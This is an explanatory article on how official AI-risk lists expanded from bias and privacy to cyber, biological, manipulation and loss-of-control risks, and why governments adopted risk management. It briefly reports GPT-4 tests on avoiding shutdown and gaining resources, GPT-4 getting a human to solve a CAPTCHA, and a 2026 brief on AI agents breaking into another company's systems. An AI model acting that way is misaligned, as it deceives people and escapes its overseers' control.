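# How the list of AI risks grew from bias to cyber, biological, misinformation and loss-of-control risks, and what risk management changed in policy

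## What counts as an AI risk and how risk lists are drawn up

An AI risk is a possible harm from building or using artificial intelligence (AI), described by its likelihood and severity. Governments, companies and researchers draw up lists of these risks to decide what to test for, what to forbid and where to spend money. Around 2020, official documents dealt mostly with biased decisions, privacy and algorithms that nobody could explain. By 2026 they also covered cyberattacks, biological weapons, manipulation and the loss of human control over AI systems. The lists grew partly because AI models became far more capable, but their contents also depend on who compiles them, from what material and with what definitions.

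### Harm, hazard and risk

Suppose a company receives 20,000 job applications a year and uses an AI model to score them, so that a recruiter reads only the best. Engineers trained the model on past hiring decisions, from which it learned to give lower scores to CVs with a career break. More women than men have such breaks. The harm is the damage done, such as a qualified woman losing her chance of an interview. The hazard is the source of that damage, here the scoring pattern the model learned. The pattern exists before anyone applies, but it hurts nobody unless the company uses the model. The risk includes both how often the pattern will deprive a qualified person of her chance and how much that loss matters.

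The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as "the combination of the probability and severity of a harm". It surveys research on the most capable AI, a project governments started at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The EU's 2024 AI Act has almost the same definition. Neither text specifies how to combine probability and severity. The simplest way is to multiply them. If the hiring model wrongly rejects one applicant in a hundred, the company can expect 200 wrongful rejections a year. A one-in-a-thousand chance of 200,000 wrongful rejections also comes to 200, but few people would treat the two risks as the same. Much of the disagreement over catastrophic AI risks is about what to do when the probability is tiny or unknown and the severity is enormous.

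*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) follows risk-management standards in defining risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. This definition leaves open whose objectives count. An employer who wants to fill posts quickly may see little risk in a hiring model that an applicant has good reason to fear. Chin also divides the path to harm into a hazard, the event it leads to, and the event's consequences. For mass-casualty weapons, the hazard is a model with capabilities relevant to such weapons, the event is the release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear agent, and the consequence is injury and death on a large scale. In hiring, the event is the scoring of a batch of applications. The steps are useful because each offers a different place to intervene. The company can test the model for bias before buying it, have a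 recruiter reread some of the rejections, or let applicants appeal.

Harm is the most loosely defined of these terms. The glossary of the 2026 safety report uses harm to define both hazard and risk, but has no entry for harm itself. Chin counts physical, emotional, financial and environmental harm, and loss of autonomy. Even with such a list, the hiring case is hard to assess. If the job goes to another qualified applicant, the total number of people in work stays the same. The harm lies in whom the company turned away and why, so measuring severity only by total loss would miss it.

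Which documents apply to the company also depends on whether its model is narrow, general-purpose or frontier AI. A model that can only score CVs is narrow AI. If the company feeds the CVs to a chatbot that can also write code and answer medical questions, it is using general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of tasks. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so an unchanged model can lose that status when better ones appear. A rejected applicant loses the same thing whichever kind of model the company uses. But the International AI Safety Reports cover only general-purpose AI, so they exclude a model that can only score CVs, however many people it rejects.

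### Misuse, malfunction and systemic risk

Bengio and colleagues sort risks by how the harm comes about. Misuse, which they also call malicious use, is harm that people deliberately cause with AI. A malfunction is harm from a system that fails or acts in ways nobody intended. They use "systemic risk" for risks that come from the wide use of AI across society and the economy.

The hiring model can pose all three kinds of risk. A manager who instructs it to reject applicants with foreign names is misusing it. The career-break pattern is a malfunction, since nobody asked for it. The third kind arises if most large employers in a country buy the same model, because an applicant with a low score is then rejected by all of those employers. None of them chose that outcome, and none could undo it alone.

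Bengio and colleagues warn that the categories overlap and leave things out. For example, they file manipulation under malicious use, because fraudsters and propagandists use chatbots to change what people believe. But they also report that products tuned to keep users engaged can foster psychological dependence without any malicious intent.

*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, the interim edition by Bengio (2024), already used the same three headings. Before that, many AI governance researchers spoke of misuse, accident and structural risk. Replacing "accident" with "malfunction" lost little, but replacing "structural" with "systemic" changed more. Misuse and accidents cause harm that some person or group could have prevented by behaving better or taking more care. Structural risk meant harm where no such person or group is easy to identify. It covered both AI's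 effects on society and the social conditions that make AI more dangerous, such as competition that leads a vendor to skip bias tests because a rival is about to launch. In the 2026 report, systemic risk covers AI's effects on society, while the pressure to put speed before safety is discussed in another chapter as an obstacle to risk management. The interim edition still included such causes in its chapter on risks, under the heading "cross-cutting societal risk factors".

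These divisions are matters of judgement. Chin surveys more than a dozen schemes for classifying catastrophic AI risks and finds the grouping "fairly subjective". One scheme divides the risks into malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. Another sorts them by who is accountable, with separate categories for wilful indifference and for weapons held by states. Sorting by accountability is useful to lawyers, while the malfunction category is more useful to engineers looking for faults to repair.

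### The two official meanings of "systemic risk"

The EU AI Act has its own definition of "systemic risk", which *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, a 2024 literature review, quotes. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, the line of firms that build on one another's products.

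The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk by the scale of the harm and the kind of model behind it, while the International AI Safety Report defines it by how the harm arises. A model that helps someone build a biological weapon therefore poses a systemic risk under the Act, but the report classes this as malicious use. A narrow model that scores CVs can never pose a systemic risk under the Act, even if every employer in Europe uses it, because it is not a general-purpose model. The Act has other rules for hiring tools. Its introductory text mentions harmful bias among the dangers of general-purpose models, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and self-replicating models, but the later code of practice for developers names only four systemic risks, and bias is not one of them. Bankers use the term in a third, older sense, to mean the collapse of a whole financial system through linked failures.

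### How compilers build their lists

Laura Weidinger and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind published an early and much-used list, *Ethical and Social Risks of Harm from Language Models*, in December 2021 and a revised version in 2022. They drew on workshops, discussions among specialists and the research literature, and listed 21 risks in six areas: discrimination and toxic language, leaks of private or dangerous information, misinformation, malicious uses, harms from the way people relate to chatbots, and environmental and economic harms. Loss of control was not among the six areas, and help with cyberattacks was one entry under malicious uses. The 2022 version separated risks that researchers had already observed in language models from risks they only anticipated. The list covers only risks that well-informed people could foresee at the time, and it gives no probabilities. It is now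 mainly of historical interest, as a record of the field a year before ChatGPT.

AIR 2024, by Yi Zeng and colleagues, collects every risk named in eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China and in 16 policies from AI companies. It sorts them into 314 categories under four headings: system and operational risks, content safety, societal risks, and legal and rights-related risks. The list is good evidence of what authorities and firms had put in writing by mid-2024, and of where their rules differ, but it is poor evidence of danger. A company may forbid something because it is common, because it is illegal or because it would attract bad publicity. The list also leans towards misuse, since use policies mostly tell customers what they may not do. A manager who tells an AI system to reject applicants with foreign names breaks a rule, but there may be no rule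 covering a system that disadvantages those applicants without anyone noticing.

The largest collection is a list of lists. The AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* presents, held more than 1,700 risks from 74 existing frameworks as of mid-2026. Its first release, in August 2024, had 777 risks from 43. Each entry links to the paper it came from, with a quotation and page number, and carries two sets of labels. One records the cause: whether a human or an AI system acted, whether the outcome was intended, and whether it came before or after deployment. The other places the risk in one of seven domains, which divide into 24 subdomains:

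| Domain | Subdomains | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | unfair discrimination, unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | 2 | leaks of personal data, attacks on AI systems |
| Misinformation | 2 | false information, loss of a shared reality |
| Malicious actors | 3 | fraud, cyberattacks and weapons |
| Human-computer interaction | 2 | overreliance, loss of human agency |
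| Socioeconomic and environmental | 6 | concentration of power, job quality, environmental harm |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | AI pursuing its own goals, lack of transparency, AI welfare |

The repository is the best place to check whether a list has left something out, but its total of 1,700 entries overstates the number of separate risks. The career-break pattern could be listed under unfair discrimination or unequal performance, and also under lack of transparency if the applicant cannot find out why she failed. Several of the 74 frameworks may describe it in different words, and each description adds to the count. The total rose from 777 because people wrote more about AI risks and the compilers gathered more of what was written.

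The entries also differ in kind. "Cyberattacks, weapons development or use and mass harm" is a risk in the sense used above. "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" is a hazard. "Competitive dynamics" and "governance failure" are conditions that make other risks worse. Someone who tried to rank all 24 subdomains by probability and severity would be comparing causes with their own effects. (Experts have since ranked 24 AI risks in a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds.)

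The EU-based literature review, *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), shows most clearly how much a risk list depends on the method used to draw it up. The reviewers searched three academic databases. They tried two sets of search terms and used the narrower one, which included phrases such as "catastrophic risk" and "societal harm". About 25% of its results were relevant, compared with 13% for the broader set. The search returned 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three researchers screened the titles and abstracts, checked 112 documents closely and kept 86. From these they identified 13 categories of risk, including control, democracy, discrimination, the environment, warfare and harms to non-humans, and 50 sources of those risks.

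The reviewers left out newspapers, blogs and anything not in English. They listed the categories alphabetically to avoid suggesting a ranking, and did not judge whether any of the risks was plausible, so a risk's inclusion among the 13 shows only that academics have written about it in those terms. A paper on biased hiring that never used "societal harm" or a similar phrase was unlikely to be included.

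### What the International AI Safety Report dropped

In the International AI Safety Reports, invited experts weigh evidence as well as collect topics. The reports are the closest thing to an official international list of AI risks, with advisers from some 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. The interim edition of May 2024 and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) each had 13 headings for particular risks, covering nearly the same subjects. The February 2026 edition has eight.

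| Part | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Harm to individuals through fake content; manipulation of public opinion; cyber offence; biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and criminal activity; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | Reliability issues; bias; loss of control | Reliability challenges; loss of control |
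| Systemic risks | Labour market; global divide in AI research; market concentration and single points of failure; environment; privacy; copyright | Labour market impacts; risks to human autonomy |

The list kept every heading under malicious use, dropped six others and added one on human autonomy. The section on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, moved from the chapter on risks to the chapter on risk management.

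After consultation, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", which they define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They say they did so because policymakers most need help where scientific evidence is most limited. A footnote lists bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of topics that the earlier edition covered and the new one does not. The research divide and market concentration also lost their headings, though the footnote doesn't mention them. For the broader concerns, Bengio and colleagues refer readers to other assessments, in particular those of a new UN panel. They trace the split to the Bletchley Declaration, the statement that governments issued at the 2023 summit, which distinguished "particular safety risks" at the frontier from wider effects on rights, fairness and privacy.

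This division of labour is reasonable, and the authors say that including a risk does not mean it is likely or severe. Nor does leaving one out mean that it is unlikely or minor. But the criterion does not clearly separate the risks that were kept from those that were dropped. Fake sexual images stayed on the list, with good reason. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had made such images of them. Yet many of the tools are cheap or free and need no skill, so the danger is not limited to the frontier. Copyright disputes were dropped, even though they concern the data used to train the newest models.

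Some subjects that the 2026 edition no longer lists as separate risks still appear elsewhere in it. Its chapter on capabilities considers whether a shortage of electricity could slow AI progress, and concludes that it probably will not before 2030. The chapter cites a projection that AI computing would need as much electricity as Austria or Finland by 2026. The 2025 edition had listed the environment as a risk in its own right. A table of reliability failures in the 2026 edition includes biased medical information as an example of hallucination, in which a model presents false statements as fact, and a privacy breach as an example of an AI agent misusing a tool. The hiring model's career-break pattern would have come under "Bias" in the 2025 contents page, but the closest heading in 2026 is "Reliability challenges".

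When the safety report mentioned the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in February 2026, the panel had not yet published anything. Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal computer scientist who chairs the safety reports, co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel's *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July. Two of its seven domains are "security, systems and environmental implications" and "human rights, information and democracy", so the environment has a heading again. The research divide and market concentration are also prominent again. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%, and warns that most countries depend on systems they can neither build nor inspect. Bias, privacy and copyright have no heading of their own, although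 the panel notes that many AI harms fall hardest on people who are already disadvantaged.

### Timeline, 2016 to 2026

- October 2016: The White House publishes *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*.
- May 2019: OECD governments adopt principles for trustworthy AI.
- April 2021: The European Commission proposes the AI Act, with rules graded by risk.
- December 2021: Weidinger and colleagues list 21 risks of language models.
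- January 2023: The US standards agency NIST issues its AI Risk Management Framework.
- August 2023: The British government includes AI in its National Risk Register.
- October 2023: President Biden orders developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests; President Trump revokes the order in January 2025.
- November 2023: Governments at Bletchley Park sign a declaration on frontier AI.
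- May 2024: The interim International AI Safety Report appears.
- June 2024: AIR 2024 compares the risks in government and company policies.
- July 2024: NIST adds a list of risks for generative AI.
- August 2024: The EU AI Act enters into force, and MIT researchers open the AI Risk Repository.
- January 2025: The first full International AI Safety Report appears.
- July 2025: The EU publishes its code of practice for general-purpose AI.
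- September 2025: California passes a law on frontier models, SB 53.
- February 2026: The second International AI Safety Report narrows its scope to emerging risks.
- July 2026: The UN's scientific panel publishes its preliminary report.
- September 2026: A US order makes "super intelligence" the executive branch's official term for AI, whatever its ability.
- September 2026: The UN panel issues a brief on AI agents that broke into another company's systems, with a press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

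## Why governments turned from ethics principles to risk management

Between 2016 and 2020, companies, governments and research institutes published dozens of statements on AI ethics. The best-known official one came from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. In May 2019 its 36 members and six other countries adopted five principles, which have no legal force. Under these principles, AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and fairness, be transparent, and be robust and safe, and the people who build and run it should be accountable for how it works.

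That same year, *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena) compared 84 such documents and found broad agreement on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But the documents differed on what those words meant, whom they applied to and how to put them into practice. For example, a welfare office that wants its fraud checks to be fair to men and women could flag the same share of each, or it could ensure that it wrongly accuses the same share of honest men and honest women. It may be unable to do both, and a guideline that only calls for fairness gives it no basis for choosing.

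*Worldwide AI Ethics* (2022), a review of 200 guidelines, found that most were non-binding and gave only general guidance on practical application. Critics such as the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt were already arguing in 2019 that principles could not settle practical problems. *Artificial intelligence ethics guidelines for developers and users* also discusses this complaint.

The OECD text did contain one practical instruction, under its safety principle, that those who build and use AI should apply systematic risk management throughout a system's life. It gave privacy, digital security, safety and bias as examples of the risks. Over the next few years, governments built frameworks and laws around risk management.

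### The risk-management cycle

Many official versions of the cycle follow ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization. It is meant for any organisation and any kind of risk, from floods to failed projects. It is guidance, and ISO does not certify anyone against it. *The Orange Book*, the UK government's manual for its departments, explains much the same steps in plainer terms.

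Suppose a welfare agency pays benefits to 200,000 people and buys an AI model to detect fraud. When the model flags a claimant, the agency's computer stops the payments, and the claimant has to prove her innocence to get them back. Before switching the model on, the agency goes through the cycle:

1. Set the context. Managers decide what they want to achieve, whom the model affects and how much risk they will accept. They want to stop fraud and pay honest claimants on time. They set a limit of 100 wrongful stops a year.
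2. Identify the risks. Staff list what could go wrong. The model may flag honest people, miss fraudsters or leak private records.
3. Analyse them. Staff estimate how likely each harm is and how bad it would be. They run the model on last year's claims, for which investigators already know the truth. It flags 3,000 people, of whom 1,000 are honest. Many of the 1,000 work irregular hours, and the model has learned to treat a jumpy income as suspicious. A wrongful stop would last six weeks on average.
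4. Evaluate them. Managers compare the result with their limit. It is ten times too high.
5. Treat them. The agency could drop the model, make errors rarer, make them less damaging, share the risk with the vendor by contract, or knowingly accept it. It decides that a caseworker must check every flag before any payment stops. In a trial, the caseworkers catch 900 of the 1,000 errors.
6. Monitor. After the launch, staff count how many stops claimants manage to overturn. ISO warns that controls do not always work as intended, and a tired caseworker may start to approve every flag.

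In practice staff go back to earlier steps as they learn more. They also consult the people affected and keep records throughout.

Setting the context decides a great deal, though it looks like a formality. The 2009 edition of the standard called it a key feature of the process because it identifies an organisation's objectives, the people with a stake in them and the different ways to judge a risk. ISO later cut that passage. Here the managers chose the limit of 100 without any claimant's agreement. If the trial is a good guide, 100 honest people will lose their payments every year while the agency stays within its limit.

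### One faulty fraud detector under four approaches

Under risk management, officials judge whether 100 wrongly stopped benefit payments are few enough to accept. A rights-based law might instead entitle each person to notice, reasons and a hearing before their payments stop, however many others are affected. Courts can also use rights to end a whole scheme. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, because it was too opaque to respect the right to private life. But people have to know about their rights and have the time and help to use them, and someone who has had no income for six weeks may lack both time and help.

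Precaution puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the technology. Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, gives the example of the Delaney Clause, a 1958 American law that banned any food additive if research showed that it might cause cancer. Under a similar rule, the agency could not use its fraud detector until it had shown that the system was safe enough. In the meantime, honest claimants would keep their money, but so would the 2,000 fraudsters, unless investigators caught them some other way. Kolt (2024) objects to strict precaution because it gives too little weight to what people lose when a useful technology goes unused.

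Under liability law, a claimant who lost her home could sue after the harm was done, and the prospect of paying damages would give the agency a reason to fix the model. In 2020 the Australian government settled a class action over "Robodebt", an automated scheme that had demanded money from welfare recipients who did not owe it. But lawsuits over AI are hard to win, because the claimant has to show that the model caused her loss even though she can't see how it works, and she may need an expert witness she can't afford. Some harms are too small, or appear too slowly, for anyone to sue over them.

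Legal scholars, including Kaminski, have made these obstacles their main argument for regulating AI risks in advance. A rule that requires the agency to test its model can protect people who would never go to court. Most laws mix the approaches. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires risk assessments and gives people individual rights. The AI Act sorts uses of AI into risk tiers and bans a few.

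### Reasons for the shift

The best-documented reason is that governments already had methods they could borrow. Kaminski traces the EU's draft AI Act to product-safety law and to a 2005 British policy that regulators should concentrate inspections where the risk was greatest. She traces NIST's framework to the agency's earlier work on cybersecurity. ISO/IEC 23894, a standard for managing AI risk, applies ISO 31000's process to AI, according to the OECD's catalogue of AI policy tools. The OECD's *Common guideposts to promote interoperability in AI risk management* compared several AI frameworks and found that all follow a similar process. The OECD's *Advancing accountability in AI* summarizes that process in four steps: define, assess, treat and govern.

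General-purpose models explain why later rules apply to the models themselves, but not why governments chose risk management. Lawmakers can write rules for a fraud detector because they know what it is for, but a chatbot has thousands of uses. Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024), in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, observe that policymakers increasingly want to regulate AI "as a technology" as well as its particular applications. This interest came too late to have started the shift to risk management, since the European Commission proposed its risk-based AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT came out. A law that grades risk by use is also a poor fit for a model with no fixed use, and Kolt counts general-purpose AI among the gaps in the early American and European proposals. Experts still disagree about how to regulate generative AI, and Selbst (2025), in *Distinguishing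 Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, describes some who want new laws and institutions and others who would adapt existing laws.

Concern about rare but very large harms also came too late to explain the turn to risk management, which was already well established when catastrophic risks became prominent in official documents in 2023. These risks did win over some people who otherwise dislike regulation. *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, a post on the think-tank blog Truth on the Market, compares AI with electricity and aviation and argues that there is a strong case against broad rules in advance. But it accepts that the most capable systems may pose cyber and biological risks that are hard to dismiss.

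Companies have reasons to like risk management, but this doesn't show that their preference caused the shift. Many critics suspect that companies pushed for it because its duties are flexible. Under most of the laws and proposals that Kaminski examined, companies assess their own risks, and much of what they find never becomes public. But ethics principles suited companies even better, because the principles imposed no duties at all. Schiff, Biddle and colleagues (2020), in *What's Next for AI Ethics, Policy, and Governance?*, looked for less obvious motives behind those documents too. Governments also had reasons to regulate lightly. Under the 2005 British policy, regulators were to encourage economic progress and intervene only when there was a clear case for protection.

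The language of risk may also have united people who disagreed about which harms matter, since people worried about welfare errors and people worried about biological weapons can both ask for a risk assessment. This is an inference from how widely the language spread, and the agreement is limited. Even the meaning of "risk" varies between frameworks, as a glossary in the OECD's due diligence guidance shows. The EU's AI Act defines risk only in terms of harm, while NIST and ISO also include good outcomes. In the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, risk means harm to people, society and the environment, rather than to the company.

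A shared vocabulary of risk can also be as vague as the ethics principles it replaced. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) examines a proposal whose milestones include a taxonomy of AI risks and research on how much AI adds to each. The paper calls these goals "extremely easy to agree with" but "unworkably vague", because nobody can tell what would count as achieving them.

### How 2023 changed the list of risks

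NIST published its risk management framework in January 2023, before the year's main events. Those events changed which risks governments used the method to address.

ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and, as Kolt notes, had 100 million users within two months. On 14 March 2023 its maker, OpenAI, released GPT-4, a much more capable model, and published an account of its safety tests. Testers had examined whether the model could help with weapons or cyberattacks, and whether it could gain resources and avoid being shut down. In one exercise GPT-4 got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. A leading developer now thought such dangers worth testing for, although the tests did not show that GPT-4 could cause a catastrophe.

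On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This placed AI beside disasters for which states already plan. Signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Their signatures are good evidence that the worry had spread to people governments were used to consulting. The statement is weak evidence about the size of the danger, because it does not specify how extinction might happen, how likely it is or what anyone should do.

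In November 2023, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration. In its main passage on risk, quoted in Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023*, the signatories stated that substantial risks may come from "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control". They were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and AI amplifying disinformation, and they saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The OECD's examples four years earlier had been privacy, digital security, safety and bias, and the declaration kept these concerns as well.

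The British government told the UK Parliament that demonstrations by its Frontier AI Taskforce and a discussion paper on the most capable models had informed this agreement. People at the summit considered misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability particularly pressing. They also discussed disinformation and inequality, and expressed a range of views. The signatories agreed on a list of concerns but did not rank them or estimate their likelihood, so in terms of the ISO cycle, they had identified risks but not yet analysed or evaluated them.

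### Kaminski's critique of risk regulation

Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, argues that choosing to call a harm a "risk" has consequences. She says lawmakers who borrow the tools of risk regulation also take on its "policy baggage", the problems already known in other fields.

Kaminski argues that regulators who focus on risk usually take a technology's adoption for granted. They try to fix its problems and seldom ask whether people should use it at all. One of her examples is NarxCare, American software that scores patients for their risk of misusing opioids. Critics fear that it disadvantages women because it may use records of trauma, and women are more likely to have suffered trauma from abuse. Kaminski notes that few people seriously call for an end to such monitoring programmes, although a legal scholar she cites found no scientific evidence that they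 reduce overdose deaths.

In principle, risk management allows an organisation to reject a technology. The Orange Book's first option for dealing with a risk is not to start or continue the activity, and Kaminski herself counts bans and licences among the tools of risk regulation. But the organisation running the process often wants the technology, and the welfare agency considered dropping its model only after paying for it. Kaminski's criticism therefore applies more to companies and agencies that assess themselves than to the method itself.

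Her next objection is that risk regulation favours harms that people can count. A regulator can set a safe level for a toxic chemical more easily than it can define a fair algorithm. Regulators may overlook harms that are hard to measure, or experts may hide a political choice inside a number. When American regulators first used animal studies to set limits for dangerous substances in food, they applied a factor of one hundred to allow for differences between animals and people. The figure looked scientific but rested largely on intuition, and the welfare agency's limit of 100 is the same kind of number. The agency also counted wrongful stops, but not the shame of a false accusation or the people who stopped claiming because they feared being falsely accused.

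Defenders of risk management can answer that risk assessment does not have to be numerical. ISO's definition of likelihood allows general descriptions as well as probabilities, and the Orange Book accepts qualitative analysis. Counting can also help vulnerable people. Staff discovered that the model singled out people with irregular hours only by counting its mistakes. Still, managers will find a numerical target easier to defend than a concern without a number. The remedy is to publish the reasons for the number and let the people it affects dispute them.

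Kaminski's third objection is that risk regulation overlooks individual harms because it relies on totals and averages. If payments stop for an average of six weeks, that figure doesn't show that one claimant lost her home in the fourth. Risk rules often give her no compensation, and sometimes they take away a remedy she had. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal regulation of medical devices blocked certain injury claims under state law. Without such claims, regulators also lose a source of information about what is going wrong.

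Under the OECD's due diligence guidance, a company that has caused or contributed to a harm should provide a remedy or help with one, which partly meets this objection. But guidance is much weaker than a claim that a court will enforce. Of the three objections, this is the hardest to answer from within risk management. Kaminski would keep risk regulation, partly because other kinds of law also fit AI badly, but she suggests using more of its tools, including the stricter ones, and adding individual rights and liability.

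She also shows that people who argue about risk regulation often have different things in mind. She finds at least four models, and each would treat the fraud detector differently:

| Model | What happens to the fraud detector |
|---|---|
| Quantitative assessment | Officials put figures on the money saved and the harm done, and compare them |
| Democratic oversight | The agency publishes its assessment before the launch, so that the public can object |
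| Regulation by priority | A regulator scores many such systems and inspects the riskiest |
| Enterprise risk management | The agency runs its own continuous process, mostly out of public view |

The models can work against each other. Staff may write less candidly about an AI model's faults if they know their assessment will become public, but claimants can't challenge an assessment that stays secret. Most AI rules and proposals in 2023 followed the last two models, and Kaminski doubted that organisations would protect the public well when so few outsiders could check their work.

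### Kolt's case for attending to rare, very large harms

Noam Kolt, also a legal scholar, sees a similar weakness in ordinary risk analysis, which encourages officials to dismiss events that seem improbable or are hard to measure. Kaminski fears that officials will overlook losses of dignity and fairness, while Kolt fears they will miss catastrophes, such as an attack on aviation through a flaw in the AI systems that control it. He calls such catastrophes "algorithmic black swans", after Nassim Taleb's term for extreme events that are hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards.

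He does not expect companies to prevent such events on their own, because developers are racing to outdo one another and most of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people. He also cites a finding that only about 2% of papers at the leading AI conference dealt with safety. He finds two gaps in the early American and European proposals besides general-purpose AI: the spread of AI tools to people who misuse them, and damage to social and political institutions. The final AI Act added duties for developers of general-purpose models, so his criticism of the European draft is partly out of date.

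Kolt proposes that governments try to anticipate large harms and use several safeguards that are unlikely to fail together. If one company's auditors miss a dangerous flaw, for example, a whistleblower or an outside researcher might still report it. He also wants oversight that can keep up as AI spreads, and experiments to find out which rules work. A regulator could pay people to find flaws in AI systems and vary the rewards at random to learn which work best. It could then plant flaws and see whether anyone reports them. These measures are the most practical part of his case because they don't depend on a good estimate of how likely a catastrophe is.

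His most contested proposal is to give extra weight to the worst outcomes when comparing costs and benefits. He draws on the maximin rule, under which a regulator chooses the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Suppose a company wants to release a model that might help terrorists make a biological weapon. Releasing it now could lead to a mass-casualty attack. Suppose also that the worst result of testing it for a year first would be losing a year of benefits. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would depend on the probability of an attack, which nobody knows. A regulator following maximin would require the tests without needing to know it.

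The maximin rule is less helpful when delay could also end in disaster, such as when the same model would have sped up a vaccine during a pandemic. It can also let one far-fetched scenario outweigh every ordinary benefit. Cass Sunstein, the law professor whose account of maximin Kolt uses, considers it a poor guide to most public policy and reserves it for cases where nobody can assign probabilities. Kolt accepts that neither regulating nor declining to regulate is safe by default. Kolt's own principle is milder than maximin because it keeps cost-benefit analysis but gives the worst cases "greater weight". He does not say how much greater, so officials would still have to decide how much ordinary benefit to give up for protection against a disaster that may never happen.

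## Bias and discrimination

Bias was the first AI harm for which lawmakers wrote specific rules. Biased decisions happen every day and usually hurt one person at a time, unlike the rare disasters that worry Kolt. Much of the early evidence came from four studies between 2016 and 2019. People still argue about the first, partly because "bias" has several meanings.

### Statistical bias, unequal errors and unlawful discrimination

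Statistical bias is consistent error in one direction. If a bank's model overestimates every loan applicant's chance of default by five percentage points, it is statistically biased, even though it treats no group worse than another. A common cause is training data that doesn't represent the people the model will be used to assess. Developers in Ohio used the records of just 452 people to build a tool for assessing defendants, and several other states then adopted it, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025).

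A model has unequal error rates if it makes some kind of mistake more often for one group than for another. This can happen without any statistical bias.

Unlawful discrimination is a legal finding that does not depend on error. An American lender that offers women cheaper loans because women default less often breaks the law even if its prediction is right. This is disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of their sex, race or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact means that a seemingly neutral rule hurts a protected group more than others. It is unlawful if the lender has no good business reason for the rule or could have used a less harmful one. The FDIC (2024), a US banking regulator, listed three ways to prove lending discrimination in its manual for bank examiners: open evidence of disparate treatment, comparisons between similar applicants,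 and evidence of disparate impact.

Disparate impact is the form of discrimination that matters most for AI. Few companies tell a model to score women lower, but a model can do so by penalising career breaks, which women take more often than men.

### Why two fair tests can conflict

Suppose a bank rejects every applicant whom its model flags as likely to default. The model works equally well on two groups of 1,000 applicants, flagging 80% of the people in each group who would default and 20% of those who would repay.

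| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Would repay | 500 | 800 |
| Defaulters flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Reliable borrowers flagged | 100 | 160 |
| False-positive rate (share of reliable borrowers flagged) | 20% | 20% |
| Precision (share of flags that are right) | 80% | 50% |

Group B could complain that half of its rejected applicants would have repaid, compared with a fifth in group A. To raise precision in group B to 80% while still catching 160 defaulters, the bank could flag no more than 40 reliable borrowers there. But the false-positive rate in group B would then be 5%, and a reliable borrower in group A would be four times as likely to be refused a loan as one in group B.

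The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set out the general rule in 2016. The base rate is the share of a group that would default:

False-positive rate = (base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)) × ((1 − precision) ÷ precision) × share of defaulters caught

If two groups have different base rates and the model makes any false positives, then at least one of its false-positive rate, its precision and the share of defaulters it catches must also differ between the groups. The bank could give both groups a false-positive rate of 5% and a precision of 80%, but only by catching 100 of the 500 defaulters in group A and 160 of the 200 in group B, which few banks would accept. A more accurate model narrows these gaps but doesn't close them, so someone has to decide which gap matters most.

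### The studies that made bias a policy issue

In May 2016, the American newsroom ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending. Reporters obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. Among people who faced no new charges, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among people who did face new charges, it had rated 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants as low risk.

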